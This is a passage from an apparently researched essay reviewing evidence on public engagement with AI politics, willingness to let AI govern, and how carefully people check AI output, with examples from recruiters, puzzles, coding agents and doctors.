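Other research hints that it is hard to mobilise people around AI. According to Battiston and colleagues, Borwein and others found in 2024 that political messages about protecting workers are less effective when the threat is automation or AI than when it is offshoring or immigration. This may be because voters see automation as inevitable, but a factory's move abroad as a decision someone could reverse. But it could also be because they expect to gain from automation as consumers, or have no obvious person to blame for it.

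### How long the effects last

Between December 2024 and January 2025, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their participants again. By then, the speeches no longer had a detectable effect on whether people wanted politicians to intervene or on their views of any particular policy. The researchers did not offer the petitions again, so the follow-up does not show how long people's willingness to act lasted.

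The groups in the follow-up were about a quarter of their original size. The researchers would probably have detected the pessimistic speech's full 6.7-point effect if it had lasted, but they could easily have missed an effect half as large. They point out that Donald Trump won the American election and the German government fell between the two surveys. These events would have affected all four groups, so they may have made a lasting effect harder to detect without favouring any one speech.

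A short speech read once is a poor model of how people usually hear about AI. Reading about layoffs every week for two years may settle someone's beliefs in a way that reading one invented speech probably won't. The fading effect shows that a single message doesn't permanently discourage or mobilise people, but it doesn't show what constant repetition does. The control group had also already heard a good deal about AI and jobs by late 2024.

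Participants in the follow-up said they had become more interested in the subject. About 40 per cent had read at least one article or blog post on AI or automation, and a quarter had looked up a political leader's position. Half said they had become politically active on the subject or would do so, mostly by discussing it with family, friends and colleagues. But people who return for a second survey about AI are probably more interested in it than those who don't, and it is easy to promise to become active later.

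### Saying yes and signing

Battiston and colleagues could check some of these stated intentions because the petitions were real. Almost 43 per cent of the whole sample, about 4,900 people, said they would sign one, and each of them received a link to their chosen petition at the end of the survey. Only 320 people signed on the website, about 3 per cent of the sample and one in fifteen of those who had said they would.

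Part of this gap comes from the design. The researchers wanted to show the link as soon as people agreed to sign, but the polling company required people to finish the questionnaire first. They then had to leave an anonymous survey and sign publicly on another website. The researchers had added about 30 fake signatures to each petition in each country to make people less worried about being identified. People who declined at that point may have wanted to protect their privacy, or may just not have wanted to spend more time.

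The people who signed also chose differently from those who only said they would. In the control group, about 27 per cent of those willing to sign chose the petition to promote AI, and about 36 per cent chose the balanced one. On the website, the petition to promote AI received 12 per cent of the signatures and the balanced one 52 per cent. Stated intentions therefore overestimated both how many people would sign and what share of them would choose the petition to promote AI.

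The optimistic speech made 30 fewer people in every thousand willing to sign. If those people were as likely as anyone else to follow through, that would mean two fewer signatures per thousand people. The real loss may have been smaller, because people whom a short speech can talk out of signing were probably not very committed. Researchers would need roughly 100,000 people in each group to detect a difference of two signatures per thousand.

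Battiston and colleagues can't trace the signatures on Change.org back to the speeches, so they can't say whether any speech changed what people did. Granulo and colleagues' main engagement result also concerns what people say they are willing to do. ScienceBlog's article begins with an imagined reader who stops voting in local elections after seeing headlines about AI and jobs, but answers in an experiment are weak evidence that people would stop voting.

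Researchers can measure action more directly. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two experiments in which people discussed one of eight political issues with a chatbot and could then sign a real British petition in a window inside the survey. Signers' names and email addresses went to the petition site, and the researchers did not keep them. This setup let the researchers match each signer to a conversation and compare actual signatures between groups. Participants also decided whether a 25p donation went to the organisation behind the petition, to another charity or to neither.

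If participants saw a window like that after either of Granulo and colleagues' two scenarios, and a neutral group saw it for comparison, we would learn whether expecting job losses changes what people do. But the survey would still present the petition to participants, while most political action requires people to find the opportunity themselves. Someone who thinks AI is unstoppable may never look for one.

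### Data centres on the ballot

Battiston and colleagues wanted to know why politicians talked so little about AI. AI and automation hardly appeared in party leaders' Facebook posts from 2020 onwards or in recent election programmes in the three countries. In March 2026, they concluded that parties were probably right to wait before talking more about AI, since voters held moderate views and strong messages did not rouse them.

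In the American midterm elections of November 2026, Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans after taking hard-line positions against data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) reports that voters also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centre development, and that the side opposing development won 40 of them.

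Voting against data centres is behaviour with real consequences, and it counts against the idea that the public has given up, because people who think nothing can stop AI have little reason to vote against the buildings it needs. Some opponents also protested in person. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) shows a protest against an AI data centre outside the municipal building in Kenilworth, New Jersey, two weeks before the election.

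Opposition to data centres is an imperfect measure of engagement with AI. Seven in ten Americans told Gallup in May 2026 that they opposed building an AI data centre in their own community, but residents often oppose large buildings, and a data centre may affect a town's electricity, water and views. Some opponents may use chatbots every day and have no wish to restrain AI, while others may believe they can block a local data centre even though they think AI itself is unstoppable.

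The towns with ballot measures were not typical either, since most ballots did not include data centre regulation and such measures tend to appear where a dispute has already started. People in those towns had a clear question to answer and a good chance of winning. The results are therefore good evidence that people act when they can see how their votes will count, but weak evidence of what they do otherwise.

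Polls taken around the election seem to conflict on how much AI mattered. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said AI was "the bottom option" in his firm's survey, with 1 per cent saying it drove their vote. But Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that a majority of voters told exit pollsters data centres were a top issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that big majorities of voters opposed building data centres in their communities.

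Both results can be true, because a voter may count data centres among several important issues and still name the cost of living as the one that decided her vote. She may also think of a data centre as a matter of electricity bills and local planning rather than "AI". Buchanan's figure suggests that few people vote mainly on AI, which fits an earlier poll in which AI came last of 13 issues. But people can give AI low priority without giving up on controlling it. When his firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

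Election results are even harder to interpret. Newsweek rated members of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster) and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the day after the election were boosters. This is evidence of a revolt against AI only if boosters made up a smaller share of the Republicans who kept their seats. If that share was also close to 87 per cent, support for AI made no difference. Republicans in Congress were much friendlier to data centres than Democrats were, so a swing against the party for any reason would have removed many boosters.

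Candidates also combined data centres with other complaints. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews defeated Senator Darlene Graham after running advertisements that called Graham "Data Center Darline" and portrayed her as caring more about the president's data centre than about people's living expenses. Voters persuaded by those advertisements may have been angry about prices, the president or the $4.5 million in campaign money that Graham had received from the AI industry. More generally, political groups that favour faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026).

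Feeling powerless did not always keep people out of politics. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said voters were angry because they felt "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control". The withdrawal claim predicts that such people will stay at home, but Mamo's account suggests that some got angry and that campaigns could use their anger. However, campaign workers mostly meet people still willing to talk about politics, and would seldom hear from anyone who had given up.

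Refusing to use AI may also be a form of resistance, but it counts as political engagement only if it is a deliberate attempt to influence how companies or governments treat AI. About half of American adults never use a chatbot, according to Pew's February 2026 survey, but that figure doesn't separate any who are boycotting AI companies from those who have no use for a chatbot or have never tried one.

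None of this evidence shows what the voters believed about AI. Pollsters could ask people whether they think AI is superior and whether anyone can stop it, then check public records for whether they voted in a local vote on data centres. Ballots are secret, so this wouldn't show how people voted, but it would show whether those who think AI is unstoppable are less likely to vote.

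## Asking whether people would let AI govern

People could also lose control of AI by handing public decisions to it. Someone who thinks AI decides better than politicians might want it to take over part of their work. In September 2025, Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) reported that the Albanian government had already appointed a chatbot called Diella as a minister.

In surveys, between a quarter and two-fifths of people favour letting AI make important national decisions or think it could decide better than their representatives. Far fewer want it to have a big role in governing, and experiments that put AI into public institutions or campaigns mostly make people warier. People can also want AI to make decisions and still want strict rules for it. For example, someone might want an AI to allocate hospital beds and also want a law that lets doctors overrule it.

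### The quarter of Europeans who said yes

The best-known figure comes from the Center for the Governance of Change's *European Tech Insights 2019*, an online survey of 2,576 adults in eight countries. Twenty-five per cent of respondents were somewhat or totally in favour of letting an AI "make important decisions about the running of the country". Support ranged from 19 per cent in Portugal to 43 per cent in the Netherlands, and graduates were at least as supportive as non-graduates.

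IE University titled its press release *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*, but the survey question didn't mention politicians, so some respondents may have imagined an AI working under ministers. The researchers suggest that the answers probably reflect mistrust of governments and politicians, though they don't compare people who trust politicians with people who don't.

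In the same survey, 70 per cent thought new technologies would do more harm than good unless appropriately controlled, and 72 per cent wanted governments to limit how many jobs businesses can replace with machines. The survey report calls it a paradox that people are disillusioned with governments yet ask them to deal with technology's effects. But 25 and 72 per cent add up to less than 100, so the two answers could have come from entirely different people.

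In the Netherlands, 43 per cent of respondents favoured letting AI make important decisions, and 74 per cent wanted to restrict machines to dangerous or unhealthy jobs. If roughly the same people answered both questions, at least 17 per cent held both views, which is about two in five of those who favoured AI decisions. The Dutch sample was only about 300 people, but it shows that someone can welcome AI into government and still want government to restrain machines.

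More recent surveys suggest that people still want control. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found in 2026 that citizens of seven countries generally preferred public governance of AI to self-regulation by companies. In IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025*, 81 per cent of Europeans said they would not trust AI to manage their personal finances. IE University also found that 90 per cent would prefer an imperfect human boss to a flawless AI.

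The question about the boss is unusually relevant because respondents had to assume that the AI was superior, and nine in ten still chose the human. Some may not have believed that a flawless AI was possible. Others may have wanted a boss who could sympathise with them, and sympathy matters less in a tax office.

### Trusting a chatbot more than a politician

The Collective Intelligence Project runs regular online discussions with people in about 70 countries. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58 per cent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that, in one round with 1,052 participants, 58 per cent trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28 per cent trusted elected officials to do so.

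The headline therefore seems to combine two questions. The separate figures show only that at least 30 per cent trusted their chatbot but not elected officials. The 58 per cent figure for trust in chatbots is also uncertain, because another article by the Collective Intelligence Project gives it as 50 per cent.

Trusting a chatbot also doesn't mean wanting it to govern. When the organisers asked whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than government representatives, 38 per cent agreed. So at least 20 per cent of participants trusted their chatbot but didn't agree with this, or at least 12 per cent if the lower figure for trust is right. Someone may trust a chatbot to give honest advice about a rash without ever having considered whether it should set the health budget.

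Distrust of politicians is an equally poor indicator of confidence in AI. Seventy-two per cent of participants did not say they trusted elected officials, but only 38 per cent thought AI could decide better. At least 34 per cent therefore neither said they trusted officials nor thought AI could decide better.

In the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, agreement that AI could make better decisions rose slightly in each of three rounds between March and August 2025. Falling trust in politicians probably doesn't explain this. The OECD's *The evolution of trust in the national legislature and its drivers* (2026) reports that 37 per cent of people in its member countries trust their parliament, and that this share stayed relatively stable between 2021 and 2025. People may be coming to think better of AI, but three rounds over a few months are too few to establish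 a trend.

Asking people to compare AI with humans may also change what they think of the humans. In the University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*, Florian Stoeckel describes a study of discrimination in public-sector hiring. He suggests that once people can imagine AI as an alternative, they may start to question whether human decisions are always best. A pollster could check for this by asking half the sample about politicians before mentioning AI.

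Some people might also want AI in politics because it could represent them more faithfully, rather than because they think it is wiser. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy*, explores software agents that would express each citizen's own preferences on individual policies. The researchers used data from 267 Brazilians to train language models to predict which of two proposals a person would choose. The best model was right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A voter who wanted such an agent would delegate the work of voting on hundreds of proposals, but would still expect her own views to count.

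### Helping to govern and governing

Americans are much more willing to let AI help with some public tasks than to give it a role in governing the country. In June 2025, Kennedy and colleagues asked Americans what role AI should play in several areas. Seventy per cent wanted it to play at least a small role in searching for fraud in benefit claims, and 61 per cent in identifying criminal suspects. Support was lower for selecting jurors, at 33 per cent, and for making decisions about how to govern the country, at 27 per cent. Only 4 per cent wanted AI to play a big role in governing, while 60 per cent wanted it to play none.

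The 27 per cent looks similar to the European figure from 2019, but most of those Americans wanted only a small role for AI. That might include summarising a report for a minister, which leaves the minister in charge.

*How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (Haesevoets, Verschuere and Van Severen, 2024) reports three British studies that examined more directly how people would share power between humans and AI. Participants wanted AI to have considerably less weight in decisions than politicians, citizens or human experts. They preferred it to advise these groups instead of deciding by itself, and accepted it more readily when a decision was less ideologically charged.

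Giving AI some weight in a decision is very different from giving it authority. Suppose a citizen would give AI 25 per cent of the weight and humans 75 per cent. The AI could settle the matter when humans were closely divided, but it could not overrule them when they agreed. Researchers who ask only whether AI should "make decisions" can't distinguish this citizen from one who wants AI to rule alone.

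Even for individual cases, support depends on what is at stake. About a third of Danes would let an AI decide instantly whether they could have a building permit, but only a fifth would let it give a diagnosis, according to the University of Southern Denmark's *Danes' support for AI in their interactions with the public sector*. Deciding on a building permit mostly means applying rules people have already made, and a refused applicant can usually try again.

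When AI takes over technical work, people may care more about the human qualities of the officials who remain. *How Using Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration Shifts Citizens’ Expectations* reports survey experiments in Norway on officials who use AI to support their decisions. Citizens tended to see technical expertise as less important in those officials, and sometimes wanted officials who were more like themselves. This is a mild form of perceived obsolescence, but people still seem to want a human in the job.

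### When AI takes over the paperwork

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people react when AI takes over routine public work. In a preregistered experiment, 1,198 people in Britain each read three stories, about processing tax returns, approving welfare benefits and assessing risk in bail decisions. The researchers randomly chose one of five versions for each subject. After each story, people answered questions about trust in government, their sense of control, and whether the state should use more or less AI.

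| Version of the story | Trust in government | Sense of losing control (1–7) | Views on AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work, often slowly | 3.21 | 4.14 | 45% want more |
| AI does it quickly and cheaply | 3.71 | 4.50 | 23% want more |
| AI does it quickly and cheaply, but the state has become dependent on it | Lower than with officials | 5.43 | 66–71% want less |
| AI does it quickly and cheaply, but its decisions are hard to challenge | Lower than with officials | 5.36 | 66–71% want less |
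| AI does it quickly and cheaply, but nobody knows how it decides | Lower than with officials | 5.43 | 66–71% want less |

When the story mentioned only AI's benefits, people trusted government more but felt less in control. Wuttke and colleagues conclude that even beneficial AI involves a trade-off between trust and control. They warn of "failure by success", in which early efficiency gains lead governments to use more AI until people notice how much control they have lost.

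The rise in trust may come mostly from better service rather than from AI itself. In the human version of the tax story, officials check returns by hand, make mistakes and delay refunds, while in the AI version a return is checked in seconds. One of the two statements used to measure trust is that government can be trusted to make "quick and good decisions", so a faster service would raise the score whoever provided it. A version of the story with quick, accurate officials would show how much of the effect comes from the AI.

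The fall from 45 to 23 per cent in the share wanting more AI doesn't show a loss of support either, because people who had just imagined AI handling every tax return may have thought that was enough.

The dependency story comes unusually close to testing a belief in inevitability. In it, the state has lost so many skilled staff that a return to human checking "would hardly be possible". In a pre-test with 301 people, this version strongly increased agreement that the government could no longer function effectively without AI. About two-thirds or more of those who read it wanted the state to use less AI, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people give up on controlling what they can't reverse.

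They also felt much less in control than people who read about human officials, so their wish for restraint rose along with their sense of lost control. This is evidence against the idea that feeling powerless makes people stop wanting limits, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would act. The story was also fictional, and readers may have wanted to stop the real British state from ending up in the same position.

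The negative versions used strong language and described more than one problem. In the dependency story about tax, the AI made systematic errors that nobody could explain, so readers had reason to doubt that it was superior. A fairer test would describe an AI that had become irreplaceable but still worked perfectly.

### AI as moderator and campaigner

Using AI in politics can also discourage people from taking part, but mainly people who are wary of it. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, 1,850 Germans read about ways of organising public political discussions. Each person saw six tasks, such as summarising contributions or checking facts, with three randomly assigned to AI and three to humans. When AI did the task, people rated the quality of the discussion 0.29 points lower and were 0.30 points less interested in taking part, a small drop of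 about 0.15 standard deviations.

People were especially hesitant about using AI to summarise and organise arguments, even though researchers consider this one of its most promising uses, but they rated AI and humans about equally for fact-checking. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch argue that deliberation also gives people a voice and recognition, which an efficient machine may not provide.

Direct experience with AI facilitation may change this. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch note that a study by Tessler and colleagues (2024) found people more satisfied with AI facilitation than with human facilitation. The German participants only read about the AI, but most people deciding whether to attend a meeting are in the same position.

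Campaigns that use AI meet similar disapproval. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026), 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain named a political issue that mattered to them. They then read about a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to talk, through either a human or a chatbot. The campaign's aim also varied between informing people and persuading them. The table shows how many points ratings changed, on seven-point scales, when a chatbot replaced the human.

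| Outcome | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Acceptability of the outreach | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Expected positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisations responsible | +0.55 | +0.48 |
| Perceived threat to freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 |

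People disapproved of the chatbot but were no less willing to talk to it. The samples were large enough to make a fall of 0.30 points, like the one in Germany, unlikely in either the United States or Britain. Differences between the studies could explain why the results differ. Each German participant saw both the human and AI versions, which encouraged comparison, while each American or British participant saw only one. The outreach in the United States and Britain also concerned an issue people cared about, so they may have wanted to argue about it more than they disliked chatbots.

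In Britain, people who usually avoid political conversations responded more favourably to the chatbot than others did when asked about taking part. They may find it easier to argue with a machine than with a stranger. AI could therefore draw some people into politics, even if most disapprove of campaigns using it.

In both countries, people who saw AI as riskier objected more strongly to its use in campaigns. They were more inclined to avoid future contact and thought worse of the organisations responsible. This fits the rival view that people who see AI as a threat want to restrain it, though avoiding a campaign is not the same as demanding rules for AI.

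### Does thinking well of AI make people willing to delegate?

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's German experiment allows a rough test, because they also asked people about AI's benefits and risks for society, in areas such as the economy and international security. People who saw more benefit were less put off by AI moderators, but the effect was weak. Each extra point of perceived benefit reduced the drop in willingness to take part by 0.07 points, and the average benefit rating was 3.76. If the scale runs to 7, someone who gave the highest benefit rating and had otherwise average views would still be slightly less willing to take part when AI moderated.

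Perceived risk mattered nearly twice as much, with each extra point adding 0.13 points to the penalty. Someone who sees great benefits in AI probably also sees fewer risks, so a typical enthusiast might not mind an AI moderator. But letting AI choose the policy goes much further than accepting it as a moderator, and someone can think AI is good for the economy without thinking it makes better decisions than people.

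The Danish survey suggests a similar conclusion, since support for AI in public services varied with how often people used AI themselves. Frequent users may have learned to trust AI, or people who already liked it may use it more, and either could happen without their believing that AI is superior.

In a January 2025 survey, about a quarter of American adults used a chatbot and thought it was smarter than they were. In another survey five months later, only 4 per cent of American adults wanted AI to play a big role in governing the country. Even if all of that 4 per cent came from the first group, more than four-fifths of the group would not have wanted this. The surveys questioned different people, so the calculation is approximate, but the gap is too large for sampling error to explain.

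## Measuring how carefully people check an AI they think is better

People who trust an AI more tend to check its work less and accept more of its mistakes. So of the three outcomes, belief in AI superiority seems most likely to reduce oversight effort. But few experiments have changed what people believe about an AI's quality and then measured how carefully they check it, and the best-known one also changed the AI's actual quality. Checking less can also be the right response to a better AI, so it is a problem only if people check less than the AI's accuracy justifies.

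### Automation bias and complacency

Long before chatbots existed, researchers in aviation, medicine and the military were studying why people fail to check automated systems carefully. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this work in 2010. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they distinguished complacency, the tendency to rely on automated advice, from automation bias, the tendency to adopt it without independent verification. They explained both as problems of attention. A busy pilot may miss an instrument's error because she is watching something else, even if she doesn't think the instrument is better than she is.

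Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and omission. A radiologist makes an error of commission if she diagnoses a tumour because the AI wrongly flagged one, and an error of omission if she misses a real tumour because the AI didn't flag it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two reasons why people follow bad advice from machines: they overlook signs of an error, or they see the system as superior to their own judgement. Only the second involves believing that AI is superior, and counting the errors people accept doesn't show which reason applied.

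Such a count also includes mistakes that people would have made anyway. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, describes a stricter measure that counts only cases where someone first judged correctly and then switched to the AI's wrong answer. The distinction can matter. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's suggestions on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. When the AI was wrong, they adopted its answer more than half the time, but they were no less accurate on those questions than people who had no help.

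### When checking is worth the effort

A check is worth making if the following is true:

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of the check

Suppose an insurance clerk reviews claims that an AI has assessed. The AI gets 5 per cent of them wrong, she catches 80 per cent of its errors, each error that slips through costs $200, and each check costs $6 of her time. A check is then worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $200, or $8, which is more than it costs. If she believes the AI gets only 2 per cent wrong, she will value a check at $3.20 and stop checking. The table shows what her decision costs over 1,000 claims.

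| AI's true error rate | She checks every claim | She checks none |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $6,000 for checks + $2,000 for missed errors = $8,000 | $10,000 |
| 2% | $6,000 for checks + $800 for missed errors = $6,800 | $4,000 |

If the true rate is 5 per cent, her mistaken belief wastes $2,000, but if it is 2 per cent, stopping saves $2,800. She stops checking in both cases, so an observer who knew only that couldn't tell justified reliance from an erosion of oversight. The observer would also need to know whether the AI's error rate was above or below 3.75 per cent, the rate at which a check saves as much as it costs.

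The rule doesn't depend on whether the AI is better than the clerk. If she would get 10 per cent of claims wrong on her own and the AI gets 5 per cent wrong, it makes half as many errors as she does, but she should still check it. Believing that the AI is superior misleads her only if she takes it to mean that the AI isn't worth checking.

She may also stop checking even if her beliefs are accurate, because the firm bears most of the loss from an error. If an error costs her only $20, say through a smaller bonus, a check is worth 80 cents to her.

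Finally, the rule assumes that she never changes a correct assessment. If she changes 1 per cent of the correct ones, at a loss of $200 each, the average loss is 0.95 × 0.01 × $200, or $1.90 per claim, and the value of a check falls from $8 to $6.10. If she changes 2 per cent, it falls to $4.20 and checking no longer pays.

### Recruiters with better and worse AIs

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether a better AI makes people work less carefully. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge from short job applications whether candidates were good enough at mathematics to interview. He built the applications from an international test of adult skills, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

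He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three AIs, and told those with an AI how often it was right. The recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback, then judged 32 more without feedback. The table shows his estimates for those 32, adjusted for differences between recruiters.

| | No AI | AI right about 75% of the time | AI right about 85% of the time | AI right more than 99% of the time |
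|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Followed the AI's recommendation | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85 per cent AI spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75 per cent AI, and followed its advice more often. They spent about as long as recruiters who had no AI, so the weaker AI seems to have made people work longer, perhaps because they had to weigh its advice against their own view. The gap between the two AI groups is what we would expect if people check less when they think an AI is better, but there is little sign that the better AI made recruiters put in less effort than they would have without one.

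The evidence is thin for Dell'Acqua's most quoted finding, that recruiters with the weaker AI made better decisions. The two groups' shares of correct decisions differed by only one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.5). The gap was larger on a ten-point scale that combined correctness with confidence, but it was still only borderline statistically significant.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters whose AI was 85 per cent accurate got 74 per cent of applications right, but could have got 85 per cent right by always following it. They overruled it on about 26 per cent of applications, although it was wrong on only 15 per cent, so they rejected correct advice on at least 11 per cent. Recruiters with the near-perfect AI overruled it about 15 per cent of the time and were nearly always wrong to do so. By the checking rule, these professionals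 relied on good AIs too little. Overruling would be right more often in jobs where reviewers know things the AI doesn't, such as how a candidate behaved in an interview.

The experiment also can't isolate the effect of belief, because the AIs differed in accuracy and the recruiters saw this. The descriptions differed in tone too. Recruiters were told that the company was "very pleased" with the better AI's candidates but only "pleased" with the weaker AI's. Collins doubts that the percentages had any effect, and proposes mixing the descriptions to find out which words mattered. If researchers gave everyone the same AI and varied only its description, any difference in checking would come from belief.

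Dell'Acqua also models why a better AI might lead to worse decisions. In the model, a recruiter can find out for certain, at a cost, whether a candidate is good. If the cost is a tenth of the value of a correct decision, she investigates only when the AI's signal implies a chance between 10 and 90 per cent that the candidate is good. If the signal implies an 85 per cent chance, she investigates and decides correctly. A more accurate AI's signal might imply a 95 per cent chance, so she accepts the candidate without investigating and is wrong one time in 20.

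She makes more mistakes with the better AI, but her choice is reasonable. Without investigating, she gets 95 per cent of the value of a correct decision, compared with 90 per cent if she investigates, after subtracting her effort. In the model, people who underrate an AI also decide more accurately, because they investigate more. But this result depends on the assumption that investigating always reveals the truth, and real recruiters working alone were right only 72 per cent of the time.

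### Accepting wrong answers to puzzles

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot but didn't know how accurate it was. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and hidden instructions made it answer some puzzles correctly and give the tempting wrong answer, with a confident explanation, on others.

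In the first of three preregistered experiments, with 359 people, those who had the chatbot consulted it on just over half the puzzles. They followed 93 per cent of the right answers it gave them and 80 per cent of the wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71 per cent when it was set to be right and 32 per cent when it was set to be wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

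People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, with each standard deviation of trust multiplying the odds by about 3.5. This is a strong link between thinking well of AI and checking it poorly, but trust is not quite the same as believing AI is superior, and the researchers didn't vary it. Participants also answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so some may have said they trusted AI because they had just relied on it.

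Surrender did not seem to involve feeling inferior either. People with the chatbot were more confident in their answers than people without it (77 per cent against 65), whereas job applicants assessed by an AI in the Italian experiments reported lower self-efficacy.

Following the chatbot may also have been reasonable. It was wrong about half the time, but few people would expect ChatGPT to do so badly on short puzzles, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to an AI is "not inherently irrational". People with access to the chatbot still solved about 51 per cent of the puzzles, five percentage points more than people without it. If they had behaved the same way whatever its error rate, access would have helped them as long as the chatbot was wrong on no more than about 64 per cent of puzzles.

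*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 319 knowledge workers, suggests a similar link between confidence and checking. Across 936 examples of AI use, people who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in themselves reported more. Participants' thinking had also shifted from producing work to verifying and integrating what the AI produced. But these are people's own accounts of their effort, and someone who finds a task easy may both trust the AI with it and see little to think about.

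*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a large behavioural study by Naito and Shirado in which people who treated an AI as an authority on predictions gave up guaranteed rewards, and continued to do so even when its predictions failed. If they had simply been estimating the AI's error rate, they should have become less deferential as it failed. The study concerns how people make choices, though, and doesn't measure how carefully they check an AI's work.

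### Checking code and diagnoses

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users about times when they had accepted output without evaluating it properly. Many described something like the checking rule, looking more closely when the stakes were high and less closely once the AI had done well several times. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

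That person may have estimated the AI's error rate correctly. But another interviewee seldom looked closely at what the AI was doing unless something had stopped working. Someone who works this way will count every hidden error as a success, so their past success with the AI will lead them to overestimate its reliability.

Dissanayake and colleagues then watched 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent, an AI that writes and runs code by itself. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it.

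Experience doesn't necessarily prevent this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed unit tests (short automatic checks of a program's parts) and treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Analysts seem to work similarly. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study of 22 professionals who first checked what procedure the AI had followed, and didn't ask whether the results made sense until something looked wrong.

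In these cases people were checking, but their methods caught few of the errors that mattered, so the share of errors caught, one of the terms in the rule, was low. In the insurance example, a clerk who caught only 20 per cent of errors would gain $2 from a check that cost $6. She would need a better way of checking, because checking more claims the same way would only waste her time.

Doctors can accept bad advice from AI and neglect good advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several randomised studies. Jabbour and others found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Goh and others found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a later trial by Goh and others, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on questions about managing patients' care but took longer, which suggests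 that a capable AI doesn't always reduce the effort people make.

*When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) describes a study of consultants at a leading firm. AI improved performance on tasks within its abilities, but on tasks beyond its abilities, consultants who blindly followed it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution.

### Handing over a decision

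People may also give up control of a decision because they don't want to be responsible for it. Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, a dissertation from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, reports two experiments on this with more than 5,600 people. Participants could either delegate or make for themselves a choice between donating a mosquito net for one child and donating vitamin A for seven children. Hüholt randomly assigned whether they could delegate to an AI or to another participant. People who delegated never learned the result.

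In the first experiment, with 800 people, 17 per cent delegated the choice when they could give it to an AI, compared with 7 per cent when they could give it to a person. In the second, with 4,843 people in the United States and Germany, the figures were 28 per cent for an AI and 18 per cent for a person.

The second experiment also suggests that wanting to withdraw from a decision can lead people to believe in AI's abilities. Some participants made a choice that could lead to a real donation, while others made a hypothetical one. When the delegate was an AI, people rated AI's ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5 if the donation was real and 2.63 if it was hypothetical. When the delegate was human, the rating was 2.47 in both cases. Hüholt argues that people talk themselves into thinking AI is capable because this justifies leaving a hard choice to it.

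If so, people think well of AI partly because they have deferred to it, and a correlation between the two will overstate the effect of the belief on deference. The shift was small, however, at less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Even the highest average was below the midpoint of the scale, so many people who delegated to the AI may not have thought much of its moral judgement.

People who delegated also felt less responsible. On a five-point scale, those who let an AI decide averaged 3.13, compared with 4.13 for those who could have done so but decided themselves. The gap was smaller when the delegate was human (3.21 compared with 3.97). Hüholt writes in her abstract that delegation lowers perceived responsibility, but participants chose whether to delegate, and she acknowledges that people who already felt less responsible may have delegated more often.

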